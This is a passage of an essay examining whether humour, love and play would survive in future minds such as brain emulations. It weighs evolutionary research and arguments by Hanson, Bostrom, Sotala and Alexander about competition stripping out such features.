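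Such a mind also does not have to laugh aloud. Minsky guessed that people first learned to laugh at their own mistakes and later learned to correct themselves silently. So although error-checking is a fair reason to expect something like amusement in later minds, it gives little reason to expect laughter.

### Proof of a quick mind

According to MindBlog's *why we laugh* (2011), Hurley and colleagues held that we laugh aloud to show others how well we clear up errors in our own minds, which attracts friends and sexual partners. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave display a larger role. In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, a summary of his 2000 book, he compared humour to the peacock's tail, which a sick bird can't grow to full splendour. Humour is similarly hard to fake, and so believable, because a dull person can't keep producing good jokes. In humans, both sexes display and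 choose mates. Miller estimated that a prehistoric couple would each have spoken about a million words before conceiving a child, which gave them plenty of time to notice if the other was boring.

In 2011 Gil Greengross and Miller asked 400 university students to write cartoon captions, which judges then rated. Students who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to write funnier captions, and the funnier students reported more sexual partners. These findings fit Miller's theory but don't establish that humour evolved for courtship. Wit could reflect general verbal skill that people acquired for other reasons, and self-confidence might both make people funnier and help them find partners.

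If Miller is right about how humour evolved, his theory counts against the recurrence premise. He argued that natural selection for practical uses often leads separate lineages to the same efficient solution, but that sexual selection works differently. It depends on small accidents of taste and tends to exaggerate them, so Miller wrote that it "rarely happens the same way twice". Peahens prefer big tails, while female bowerbirds choose males that build and decorate elaborate bowers. A species that needed to display its intelligence might use chess problems or very long poems instead of jokes. On this account, humour exists because it displays intelligence, and the need for such display may well remain, but that gives little reason to expect that jokes will meet it.

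The need would also change, because ems could reproduce by copying and wouldn't have to win a mate, though they would still want capable partners and employees. An employer could test an applicant by running a copy on the job for an afternoon. One advantage of wit as a test is that it is hard to prepare for, since candidates can't easily rehearse a joke about something that happened ten seconds ago. Later agents would probably want unpredictable tests for the same reason, but the questions needn't be funny.

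### Laughing together

The psychologist Robin Dunbar thinks laughter replaced some of the grooming that monkeys and apes use to maintain friendships. Grooming releases endorphins, the body's own opiates, but an animal can groom only one partner at a time, and no primate spends much more than a fifth of its day on it. Dunbar puts natural human groups at about 150 people, and calculated that maintaining one by grooming would take more than 40% of the day. Laughing together can have a similar effect on several people at once, without touch.

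In 2012 Dunbar and colleagues tested part of this theory in six experiments. In the laboratory, they used devices such as a frozen sleeve on the arm to measure how much pain people could stand before and after watching either comedy or something less amusing. People could stand more pain after laughing, but not after watching pleasant videos that didn't make them laugh. The researchers took this as a sign that laughter had released endorphins. In 2017 Sandra Manninen and colleagues found more direct evidence when they scanned the brains of 12 men who had watched comedy with close friends and detected a release of the body's own opioids.

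Neither experiment measured friendship. Alan Gray, Brian Parkinson and Dunbar came closer in 2015 with a study of 112 students, who watched videos in groups of four. Those who watched comedy then told each other more intimate things about themselves. That is a plausible first step towards a bond, but it is far from showing that laughing together makes groups last longer.

Shared laughter may also help people choose whom to bond with. Thomas Flamson and Clark Barrett proposed in 2008 that a joke tests for shared knowledge. If you laugh when I compare a meeting to one of our old headmaster's assemblies, I learn that you remember them as I do. Many kinds of agents could need such a test, because agents who share assumptions can cooperate without explaining everything. But minds that could compare their memories directly would have a faster way to find out what they share.

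The endorphins are less likely to carry over. An accurate em would have a simulated version of them, so laughing with friends would presumably still strengthen its friendships. A mind designed differently might have no such response, and its designers could make it loyal from the start or have it rely on contracts. Any society with more than one agent needs something to hold alliances together, but that could be a membership fee rather than laughter.

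### If jokes have no function of their own

Humour may also be a by-product. Miller complained that some evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, had dismissed it as a non-adaptation because they looked only for efficient aids to survival. This was a little unfair to Pinker, who had suggested in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that jokes help people deflate those who claim authority over them. But the by-product explanation is still a serious possibility, even though all peoples laugh. A universal trait can be a by-product, as the navel is of the umbilical cord.

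Even *Inside Jokes* treats comedy partly as a by-product. It argues that mirth evolved to reward people for correcting their own beliefs, and that comedians then learned to trigger it on purpose, as confectioners do with the taste for sugar. On this view, mirth could have a function even if jokes have none. In that case, Hanson's argument gives no direct reason to expect jokes in the far future. They would last only as long as the trait they exploit, and later beings who could redesign their own minds might remove a pleasure that took up their time, or make it harder to trigger.

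Machines could keep making jokes for a while without any need for them, because language models learn to joke from human writing. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were the same 25 jokes. Later models have a wider range, but they too learned from people. While humans are around, machines also have a practical reason to understand human humour, though not to make jokes of their own. The MIT Press Reader's *Does Not Compute* suggests that a program which recognised irony could tell whether an oddity in an email was deliberate or a mistake, and warn the writer if the recipient was likely to take offence.

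Minsky doubted that humour has a single function. He thought evolution had combined several older mechanisms, including signals of aggression and appeasement, and that people use one word for the result. If so, humour is more likely to last in humans than any one of the four accounts implies, because it could lose one use and keep the others. But a new kind of mind would have no reason to combine these uses. It could serve each one separately, in ways a human would not connect, by marking its war games with a code word, checking its beliefs on a schedule, testing its recruits and signing contracts with its allies.

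## Love: attachment and commitment

People use the word "love" for several attachments that may have evolved for different reasons. Parents love their children, couples love each other, and friends can stay devoted for decades without being related. In each case someone cares about a particular individual, not only about what that individual provides. Parents who lose a baby are not consoled by the thought that they could have a healthier one.

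Parental love has the most obvious function, keeping helpless young alive. Human childhood is very long. Fletcher, Simpson and colleagues note in *Pair-Bonding, Romantic Love, and Evolution* (2015) that in many hunter-gatherer societies men don't produce more food than they eat until they are about 18. On the usual account, romantic love evolved to hold two parents together so that both would feed and protect their children.

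Friendship may be a kind of insurance. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides observed that banks are least willing to lend to the people who most need money, because those people are the least likely to repay. A hunter with a broken leg has the same problem. Allies who helped him only in expectation of repayment would abandon him, but a friend who thinks he is irreplaceable would still bring him food.

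The evidence that parents improve their children's survival is stronger for mothers than for fathers. Fletcher and colleagues describe a review of societies with little modern medicine. In every population studied, a mother's death made her children more likely to die, but a father's presence improved survival in only 7 of 22 studies. One likely reason is that grandparents and other relatives often take over an absent father's role.

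### Romantic love across cultures

Many historians and anthropologists used to think that romantic love was a European invention. Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, checked this against written records of societies around the world. By romantic love they meant an intense erotic attraction in which someone idealises another person and expects the relationship to last for some time. They began with a standard list of 186 societies, which anthropologists had chosen partly to avoid counting neighbours that copied each other. They dropped 20, mostly because the records said too little, and counted love as present in a society if they found any one of these:

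- accounts of personal anguish and longing
- love songs or folklore about lovers' motives
- couples eloping out of mutual affection
- local people's own statements that passionate love exists
- the ethnographer's statement that it exists

They found at least one in 147 of the remaining 166 societies, or 88.5%. The true share is probably higher, because only one ethnographer of the other 19 societies distinguished love from lust and said love was absent. The rest mentioned affairs without giving the motives. Charles Lindholm's *Love and Structure* connects anthropologists' neglect of the subject with Ralph Linton, who suggested in 1936 that Hollywood-style love might be about as common as genuine epileptic fits.

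The survey is strong evidence that love is not a European invention. But one folk tale was enough to count a society, so the survey can't show how many people in each society fell in love or how love affected their lives. Jankowiak and Fischer suspected that love was more common among Americans than among the Yanomamo of the Amazon. Finding love almost everywhere also doesn't establish its function. And because every society was human, the 147 count as a single case for a forecast about other kinds of mind.

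The survey covered only the first two years of a relationship and deliberately left out the calmer companionship that may follow. If love evolved to hold parents together, it has to last longer than two years. Fletcher and colleagues cite a US survey in which 40% of women and 35% of men who had been married for over 30 years said they were very intensely in love. They also report that people in committed relationships pay less attention to attractive strangers. When researchers led people to believe that a stranger fancied them, the more committed people were, the more they played down the stranger's looks. This is the most direct evidence that love discourages people from looking for someone else.

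Fletcher and colleagues consider four objections: arranged marriage, polygyny, infidelity and divorce. They answer that parents and children want similar things in a spouse, and that only 5% to 10% of men have more than one wife even where custom allows it. Infidelity is fairly common, but a median of only about 3% of children have a different father from the one assumed. Divorce is harder to explain away, because nearly four in ten marriages among the !Kung of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania end within five years. Fletcher and colleagues compare these early marriages with living together in the West, where many couples also part before the rest settle down. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that love is at best a partial guarantee that a couple will stay together.

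Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024) tested the theory less directly, but on a much larger sample, in *Love as a Commitment Device*. They asked 86,310 people in 90 countries how likely they would be to marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. If love secures commitment, those with the most to lose from a break-up should insist on it most. Women did insist on love more than men. People with poorer prospects and people with more children also insisted on it more, but these two effects were tiny. So did people in more developed countries, although they can usually cope better with a break-up. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because films and songs there promote romantic love. They also acknowledge that a hypothetical question can't show whom people would really marry.

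### Pair bonds in other animals

Pair bonds evolved separately in birds and mammals. Fletcher and colleagues report that about 81% of bird species form them, compared with about 11% of primate species. Care of the young has evolved even more widely, and some fish, frogs and insects guard their eggs or feed their offspring.

Biologists disagree about why mammals form pairs. In 2013 Kit Opie and colleagues compared 230 primate species and concluded that males began to stay with one female to stop rivals from killing their infants. Killing a nursing infant benefits a rival because the mother can then conceive again sooner. In the same year Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock studied mammals more generally and found that pairs evolved where females lived so far apart that a male could not guard more than one. Both studies found that fathers began caring for their young only after pairs had formed.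 Cooperation between parents may therefore explain why some pair bonds persist, but not how they began. Beings who reproduced by copying would not face rivals who kill infants or mates who live far apart.

Love between human couples may also owe much to mammalian history. Lovers use baby talk and pet names, gaze at each other for a long time and become distressed when apart, much as parents and infants do. Fletcher and colleagues think a mechanism that already bonded mothers to their young evolved to bond couples too. Oxytocin, a chemical involved in both kinds of bond, seems to be part of that mechanism. Prairie voles, which form pairs, have many oxytocin receptors in brain areas where the closely related montane voles, which don't form pairs, have few. If this account is right, a lineage that never nursed its young might form pairs by quite different means. Termite kings and queens, for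 example, stay together for years, presumably without any emotional attachment.

### Why a feeling would help

Pairing recurs among animals, but that doesn't explain why staying together should involve a strong feeling. The economist Robert Frank proposed an answer in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Frank accepts that people shop around, and in a newspaper column, *In the Quest for Love, Costs vs. Benefits* (2013), he wrote that economists believe the search for a partner follows essentially the same cost-benefit logic as any other market. But nobody can meet every possible partner, so people settle for someone good enough. If someone slightly better turned up later, a partner who chose by calculation would leave. Knowing this, each partner would hold back from anything they would regret if the other left, such as having a child or giving up a job to move.

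This is a commitment problem, in which both people would gain by making a binding promise but neither can make it believable. In an invented example, Anna and Tom can keep separate flats and careers, worth 8 to each of them, or build a life together, worth 10 to each if it lasts. If they build a life together, there is a 25% chance that Anna alone will later meet someone worth 11 to her, a 25% chance that Tom alone will, and a 50% chance that neither will. Whoever is left behind gets 0, having given up too much. Attachment makes leaving painful, which reduces the value of a new partner by 3.

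| Who is attached | Anna expects from a life together | Tom expects from a life together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only Anna | 7.5 | 10.25 |

Without attachment, each expects (0.5 × 10) + (0.25 × 11) + (0.25 × 0) = 7.75 from living together. That is less than 8, so they keep their separate flats, although both would prefer a lasting life together. Promising to stay doesn't help, because anyone who met a better partner would gain by breaking the promise. If both are attached, leaving for a new partner is worth only 11 − 3 = 8, so they stay together and each gets 10, which is more than the 8 they would get by living apart.

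If only Anna is attached, Tom does even better than if he loved her back. So he has a reason to pretend he does, and Anna would lose by believing him. Frank argued that love works as a guarantee because people can't easily choose to feel it or stop feeling it, and because it shows in the face and voice. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk for half an hour before playing a game for money, and found that the strangers could predict better than chance who would cheat. Cheating a stranger is very different from leaving a spouse, but the experiment supports the idea that people can partly read each other's intentions. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, concluded from Frank's argument that people do well to avoid a partner who wants them for purely rational reasons.

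The guarantee has limits, because either partner would leave for someone worth 14, who would still be worth 11 after the pain of leaving. A limited guarantee fits the divorce figures better than the idea that love binds people for life.

### When the needs change

If people could copy adult minds, most new minds would need no upbringing. Someone would still have to raise the original, but a firm could pay professionals to do this and spread the cost over all the copies. There would be much less need for parental love, and couples would have one less reason to stay together.

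The need for friendship looks more durable. An em that couldn't afford to keep running would be much like the hunter with a broken leg. It could buy insurance, but a policy covers only the misfortunes its drafters thought of, and a friend may help with the others. Saved copies would make some misfortunes less serious, so the need for friends might shrink but not disappear.

Commitment is also a very general need. It arises whenever two agents have to give up something they can't recover to do something together, such as raising a child or founding a company. A contract can sometimes meet this need. If Anna and Tom each faced a penalty of 3 for leaving, they would stay just as surely as if they were attached. But a court can tell whether Tom has left much more easily than whether he has stayed and become cold and unhelpful, which gives humans a good reason to want love as well as a legal marriage.

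Minds that could read each other's code might manage without love, just as they might uphold law without boycotts. But Tom would have to show Anna that he couldn't rewrite the code that kept him loyal and kind to her, because an attachment he could delete when he met someone else wouldn't reassure her. A locked preference for Anna would solve the problem as well as love does, and could do so without any longing for her or pleasure in her company. Some minds may be too complicated to understand even with full access to their code. They would still need outward signs of loyalty that are hard to fake, and Frank's argument would apply to them more strongly.

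### Attachment after an institution takes over

The kibbutzim, Jewish collective farms in Palestine and later Israel, tried to meet one of these needs differently. For decades, most of them housed children together from soon after birth. Trained carers fed, washed and taught the children, a watchwoman listened for them at night, and parents saw them for a few hours in the late afternoon. The founders hoped to free women for other work and to weaken the family's hold on its members.

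Kibbutz children's houses did raise children, but parents remained attached to their children, and many mothers disliked the nights apart. Kibbutzim increasingly let children sleep at home from the 1970s, and the last ones gave up communal sleeping in the late 1990s. In a small study published in 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared kibbutz infants with similar daytime care. Of those who slept in a children's house, 48% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home.

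Communal sleeping also ended partly because the kibbutzim had grown richer and could build larger flats, and because their members had become less committed to collective life. Even so, the episode suggests that parental love in humans can outlast much of the need for it, since parents went on loving their children through the half-century in which an institution did most of the practical work of raising them.

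The Oneida Community in New York State made a similar attempt with romantic love. From 1848 its members regarded every man as married to every woman, and its leaders separated couples who became too fond of each other, but some members still fell in love. The community gave up the system in 1879, partly because of pressure from local clergy and disputes over the leadership, and many members then married.

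### Love among ems

Ems would start with human brains, so their attachments should be at least as persistent. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson called ems "very human" and said they would argue, fall in love and strive for status as people do. He assumes their owners could run them faster or slower but would find it hard to modify them in other ways. He also assumes that practices whose causes nobody fully understands will continue. For example, he expects ems to swear because people do, whichever theory of swearing is right.

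The forecast that ems would inherit love from the people they are copied from is fairly good, because an em that couldn't love would be a poor copy of most people. It doesn't depend on love being useful to ems, but it would fail if someone learned how to edit them. It also covers a short period. Fitch quotes Hanson's suggestion that the age of em might last only a year or two before something stranger follows, although it would seem like thousands of years to the ems.

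Ems would love in unusual circumstances. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that most of them would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. Millions would therefore remember the same mother, and very few would raise a child. Fitch noted that firms might copy couples together, and one couple's divorce could then unsettle all the other copies of that couple. If one partner were in greater demand at work, some of that partner's copies would have no spouse.

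*The Age of Em* also mentions an "open source lover", apparently a mind that anyone may copy for company. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander illustrated the idea with a couple whose jobs force them to run at very different speeds. She lets him run a fast copy of her whenever he is lonely. Hanson reckoned that an hour with an equal partner should be worth at least about half as much as an hour with the best open source lover, presumably because someone who runs such a lover pays for two minds, while equal partners each pay for one. In Anna and Tom's terms, everybody would always have another offer, so couples would need stronger attachment to stay together.

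### Love from a process that did not love

Minds built from scratch would not inherit love by copying. *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a dialogue between someone amazed that natural selection produced love and someone who explains how it did. Selection has no aim and favours whatever genes leave more copies. But it produced creatures that act on feelings rather than calculating their genes' interests, which is why a mother can love an adopted child. Friendship may have started as an alliance, but people try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and someone with many true friends is more formidable. This is close to Frank's argument. In Yudkowsky's account, selection's single criterion "shattered into a thousand values", and people came to love art, causes and strangers as well as their families.

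On this view, love was shaped by the hunter-gatherer life in which it evolved. Yudkowsky doesn't say outright that it would not arise again, but nothing in his account guarantees that it would. He developed this worry the next year in *Value is Fragile*. A process with different pressures could produce capable minds that love nothing. One reader of *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* went further, commenting that cooperation and parenting are perfectly possible without love.

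Parental care and pair bonds have evolved many times in animals, which is some evidence that love is not a single lucky accident. But they evolved in animals with vulnerable young or rivals to fend off, and care for offspring does not always involve anything like human love. There is no comparable evidence that love of art or of strangers has evolved repeatedly.

Yudkowsky ends with a story in which distant descendants ask their parents how they came to be able to love. The parents answer that they loved too, and created their children to love. Love lasts in this story because each generation wants its successors to have it and knows how to give it to them. Human parents have never needed to know how, because their children are born with the capacity.

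## Would competition keep these features or strip them out?

Parents who want their descendants to love may find that descendants who don't love do better. The functional argument needs a process that preserves useful features, and Hanson relies mainly on competition. But competition removes features that do more harm than good, and it can also remove useful ones when an alternative has a greater net benefit. A café that pays a pianist £70 a night and gets £90 of extra custom gains £20. If a loudspeaker brings in £60 and costs £1 to run, the café would gain £59 by using that instead, and rivals that have already switched can undercut it.

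### How a small cost adds up

Suppose that a population contains agents who play and agents who never do, and that playing lowers the players' growth by a fraction *s* in each generation. The odds, meaning the number of players for each non-player, then shrink by the same factor every time. After *n* generations,

odds = starting odds × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

| Cost per generation (*s*) | Generations (*n*) | Odds multiplied by | Players' share, starting from 99% |
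|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.37 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.4% |

A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, but a thousand daily rounds of copying take less than three.

Here *s* is the disadvantage of playing minus any benefits. If players learn enough from their games to make up for the time they spend, *s* is zero or negative, and they stay as common as they were or spread.

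The calculation also assumes that the disadvantage of playing never changes, that players have no niche, that competition is unrestricted, and that offspring always take after their parents. Any of these assumptions could be false. Jokers might be more useful when they are rare. Players might survive by doing some kind of work better than anyone else. A government might limit how fast non-players multiply. And if one in a thousand offspring of non-players took up playing in each generation, a 1% disadvantage would reduce players to a tenth of the population but no further.

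### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what might happen if these features were a disadvantage in competition. He was arguing against the belief that evolution will go on producing good things because it has produced minds and culture. He thought nobody had strong grounds for confidence in that, though he didn't predict that evolution would go wrong.

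In his first scenario, ems learn to exchange parts of their minds. An em rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to phrase its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to run its personal life. Modules that fit a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages further standardisation. An em that still does its own arithmetic is less efficient and gradually loses ground to the others. The result could be a society with great wealth and intelligence but no conscious beings to enjoy them.

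Bostrom accepted that this might not happen. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, in which case the most efficient unit could still be roughly the size of a human mind. Coase's reasoning about firms applies here too. Whole minds will survive if fitting bought-in parts together costs more than it saves. Even an em that hires an executive module still has goals for the module to serve and still enjoys the results. For the scenario to happen, collections of modules with no such owner would also have to outcompete those that have one.

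In the second scenario, agents stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom listed humour, love, friendship and parenting among the activities people enjoy for their own sake. A taste for them helped our ancestors reproduce, but it might not help later beings.

One reason for doubt is that human desires are already poorly adapted to present conditions. If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would donate as much as they could to sperm banks. Incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, as people have few children and take years to raise them. Ems would need no childhood and could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double in days. No economy could grow that fast for long, since even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly. Incomes would fall until most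 agents could barely afford to keep running and could no longer ignore small costs.

Bostrom noted that this can't be the whole explanation, because people joked and danced in the Stone Age, when their desires did suit their conditions. He considered the theory that such behaviour advertises hidden qualities, as some accounts of humour hold, but doubted that this would preserve joking and dancing. Ems needn't win mates, and they may be able to prove their qualities with fewer resources, just as lenders already prefer a bank statement to a Rolex. Costly signals may also not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

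Bostrom also distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. Agents who keep these pleasures might die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The formula above gives only shares, so it is compatible with either. If the whole population grew a millionfold while the players' share fell from 99% to 0.4%, there would be about 4,000 times as many players as at the start. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because others would have used up resources that the players could have put to better use, but Hanson's forecast that some version of play will exist would be correct.

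### A virus that only had to copy itself

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, gave a more pessimistic version of the argument in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He compared the future of humanity to an experiment from the 1960s. Sol Spiegelman's team put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. They let it multiply, moved a sample to a fresh tube, and did this 74 times. In the tube, the RNA no longer needed the instructions for making a protein coat and infecting new cells. Shorter strands copied faster, so they took over.

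Sotala writes that the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases, the units of its code, to 220. The team reported in 1967 that the RNA had lost 83% of its length by the 74th transfer, which would leave several hundred bases. The shortest strands came from later work. People now call the shortened RNA Spiegelman's monster.

Sotala thinks people have stayed recognisably human because of constraints that technology will loosen. One is that minds are separate. If brains could link up and merge, there might be no distinct parties left to trade or go to court. Another is that people can't edit their desires. Someone who could might turn up their contentment slightly on a bad day, then slightly more, until they wanted nothing else. Whenever a constraint loosens, anyone who drops the features it made necessary gains an advantage. "If you don't do it, then someone else will", he wrote, and he expected humanity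 to vanish eventually.

The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly discard functions that the surroundings already provide. But Spiegelman's team supplied almost everything the strands needed, and copying speed was nearly all that mattered. The short strands could not have infected a bacterium, so they would not have lasted outside the laboratory. Agents in an economy have to find energy, anticipate rivals and invent things, and they can make a living in many ways.

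A reader of the essay mentioned a closer comparison, Tom Ray's Tierra. In this simulated world, which Ray, a biologist, created around 1990, small computer programs competed to copy themselves. These programs also became shorter, but some became parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, and others evolved resistance to the parasites. Even a contest purely in copying produced an ecology with several ways to succeed, though none involved anything like humour or love.

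### Editing the workers

An employer could edit an em directly, while natural selection depends on useful mutations. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch, and that small changes to their brains might greatly reduce the desire for romantic bonds without making them less productive. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander expected this to happen about ten minutes after the age of em began.

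Alexander added two changes of his own. Stimulants help people concentrate, but employers avoid giving them to workers partly because the drugs are addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body, and its owner could restore it from a backup if anything went wrong, so a firm might keep its whole workforce permanently stimulated. Firms might also control their workers' reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, because free workers are more productive and would cost no more than subsistence, but Alexander thought that having someone else control your pleasure would be worse than slavery. Widespread disgust wouldn't prevent this control, because employers could copy the 1% of people who didn't object.

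He feared this would lead to what he called an Ascended Economy. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines. Banks then replace its shareholders, and other automated firms replace its customers. Such an economy could grow forever without benefiting anyone, which would be an extreme form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

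Hanson's main answer to all this is his assumption that ems would be hard to modify. That might hold for a while, since a crude change that removed romantic love could also damage loyalty to colleagues. But Alexander pointed out that researchers could test changes on thousands of identical copies and reload any that died. The difficulty of editing ems would therefore probably not protect love for long unless the law restricted these experiments.

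Alexander's review also shows how a feature such as leisure could last and still fill very little of anyone's life. In the example, a firm lets one em take a holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of that em, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work cheerfully. Only about 0.1% of the firm's em-days are holidays, so the firm could justify them even if they improved the work only slightly. The other 99.9% are working days.

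### Whether play pays for itself

In *Play Will Persist*, Hanson replied to the fear that poor, hard-working ems would stop playing. Foragers and farmers also lived near subsistence, yet their lives were full of play. Many animals also play a lot, including birds, turtles, fish and some invertebrates, though nearly all of them face fierce competition.

Play also has large disadvantages. Young animals use an estimated 2% to 15% of their daily energy on it, and it makes them easier to catch. One biologist watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, 22 of which had been playing just before. Hanson argued that a behaviour with such large disadvantages would not be so common unless it brought large gains. He thinks play helps animals and people practise skills, discover new ways of doing things, build trust and establish status. These benefits probably make *s* in the formula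 zero or negative for play.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks poverty alone would end play. It is less effective against Bostrom, whose argument depends on new abilities as well as low incomes. A seal pup has to practise for itself because its mother can't copy her skills into it. A firm could let one em learn a skill through play and then copy that em, so most ems would not need to practise. Direct inspection might similarly replace play as a way to build trust or settle status.

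The argument from discovery holds up better. Firms can't copy an idea nobody has had yet, so those that compete by inventing things would still need minds that try out possibilities without knowing which will work. Lantz paraphrases Hanson as telling Mowshowitz that, for this reason, work requires a lot of play. This is a strong argument for exploration, but it would justify play only for the ems whose job was to invent, and it doesn't show that exploring has to be fun.

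The research Hanson quotes also contains some evidence against him. Play evolved independently in several groups of animals, but many groups later reduced or lost it. Animals that play tend to have adequate or abundant food, and they stop when starving. Ems at subsistence might be closer to starving animals than to well-fed ones, though Hanson expects they would feel no hunger. He sees little doubt that ems would play early in their era, but says it is hard to offer much assurance of anything in the indefinite future.

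### Room for variety

In his other reply, Hanson challenges the assumption that there are no niches. He told Mowshowitz that a larger economy allows more variety and more slack, meaning resources not needed for survival. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes him as expecting distant descendants to redesign themselves into "a vast space of possible creatures" and split into diverse local economies and cultures.

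Mowshowitz objected that optimisation makes things more alike, and that variety falls sharply wherever humans have optimised heavily. A wheat field has far fewer species than the meadow it replaced. Hanson answered that human needs are simple, so people promote the few species useful to them at the expense of the rest. He added that larger cities, firms and nations produce more innovation per person.

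Hanson is partly right, because a larger economy can support more unusual trades. A large city can keep a harpsichord maker in business when a village can't. But the harpsichord maker needs customers with money to spare, and if everyone lived at subsistence, the trade would disappear even in a huge city. So for the variety that Hanson predicts to include things people value now, somebody with a surplus would have to want to pay for them. Owners of capital might, including the retired humans whom Hanson expects to be rich. Otherwise, a more varied economy might just contain more kinds of specialised worker.

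### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has warned about what he calls cultural drift, which creates a difficulty for his own argument. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a LessWrong post, summarises his 2024 talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference. In his account, there used to be many cultures, and famine and war weeded out those that worked badly. In the last couple of centuries many cultures have merged into a few, which face much weaker selection. They continue to change, but little now removes the harmful changes.

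Hanson argues in *AI is Acceleration* (2026) that competition between firms has kept work, business and technology under strong selection, and has made work more regimented. People have used their growing wealth to keep the rest of their lives free from such control. He thinks love, friendship, parenting and governance have therefore drifted into forms that are no longer adaptive. He expects selection to change them eventually, probably through tighter constraints from large capitalist organisations.

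If he is right, the fact that people now love, befriend and govern each other in certain ways is weaker evidence that those ways are useful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay, "Betrayed by Culture", in which Hanson says he had wanted to assume that his culture's existence suggested it would serve him well, but he no longer trusts it. Yet his argument to Aaronson similarly assumed that features of society exist for good reasons.

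Hanson could answer that love and law are much older than the drift. They lasted through thousands of years of strong selection, and the drift doesn't weaken that evidence of their usefulness. This is a fair reply, but it changes the forecast. Selection supported older forms of love and law, which in many farming societies meant arranged marriage and obedience to elders. The survival of arranged marriage is little reason to expect that marriage for love will last. Markets are less affected, because firms still compete.

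One reader objected to Hanson's use of "adaptive", arguing that modern culture must have been better at spreading than the older cultures it replaced. A culture that is becoming more common is adaptive by the definition used so far. But if it spreads by persuasion while its members have few children, it may eventually run short of people to persuade. Hanson often makes this point about falling birth rates, and he expects small, fertile religious groups to outgrow the mainstream.

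Bostrom cited a similar group, the Hutterites of North America, whose women had about nine children each in the mid-twentieth century. Each colony holds its property in common, so its members trade little with each other, but they marry, raise their own children and enforce strict rules. This suggests that selection among biological humans wouldn't soon strip out love or law, though the example would be a poor guide once minds could multiply without having children.

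Hanson's later writing brings him closer to Bostrom, since both now hold that modern people have desires their circumstances no longer reward. In October 2026, Hanson warned in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling forever unless people find a way to adapt without mass death and fragmentation. Repeated collapses would at least show which institutions people rebuild, and would probably favour the useful ones.

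### Controlling the competition

Bostrom asked what people could do if competition tended to remove what they value. They might try to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Careful copying could stop random mutations, but such competitors could still arise because minds change as they learn, and some people alive now would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He thought it more practical to change what competition rewards. A government could tax agents that outsource their minds and subsidise those that don't. In the formula, if playing slows growth by 1% a generation, a tax that slows the non-players by the same amount reduces *s* to zero.

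Individuals who value play could each leave others to pay for it, as with other shared goods. A country could subsidise play, but only for a while, because the subsidy would slow its growth and countries without one would overtake it. Selection would then act between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals.

The conclusion is sound if keeping these features is a large disadvantage or the period is very long. If the disadvantage is small, a dominant power would have more time before its rivals caught up. For example, if it were twice the size of all its rivals combined and grew 0.1% more slowly per generation, they would need about 700 generations to catch up.

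Bostrom suggested that a singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code rather than a dictatorship. It could keep control across interstellar distances by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. He acknowledged that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Sotala doubted that any such plan would work. In Lantz's version of the Mowshowitz talk, Hanson said that people have little experience of global governance, which has "enormous perils". Mowshowitz largely agreed, but was willing to accept those perils to avoid an AI that destroyed everything good.

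### When nothing depends on them

Without a singleton, great wealth would not end competition for long if agents can copy themselves freely, because their numbers will grow until the surplus is gone. Lasting abundance therefore also requires someone to limit reproduction. Under such a limit, these features could last because people chose or inherited them, even if they were no longer useful.

Bostrom returned to this possibility in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved practical problems. Machines would do all the work, and he argued that much leisure would lose its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a treatment could keep them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. Robots might even do many parenting tasks better than parents.

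He nevertheless found several reasons to keep doing things. Some activities are worth doing for their own sake. People can also adopt goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they insist on using clubs to get the ball into the hole. And other people may want you in particular to do something. Your grandmother, for example, may want a letter that you wrote, even though a machine could write a better one.

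By these standards, love and humour would have a better chance of lasting than law and markets. People enjoy jokes for their own sake, and they love particular people, whom a more capable substitute can't replace. Few people would miss contract disputes or grocery bills, though some might keep a street market going for fun, as people still sail boats. Under open competition, law and markets probably have the better chance, because rivals who feel neither love nor amusement may still need to trade and keep the peace.

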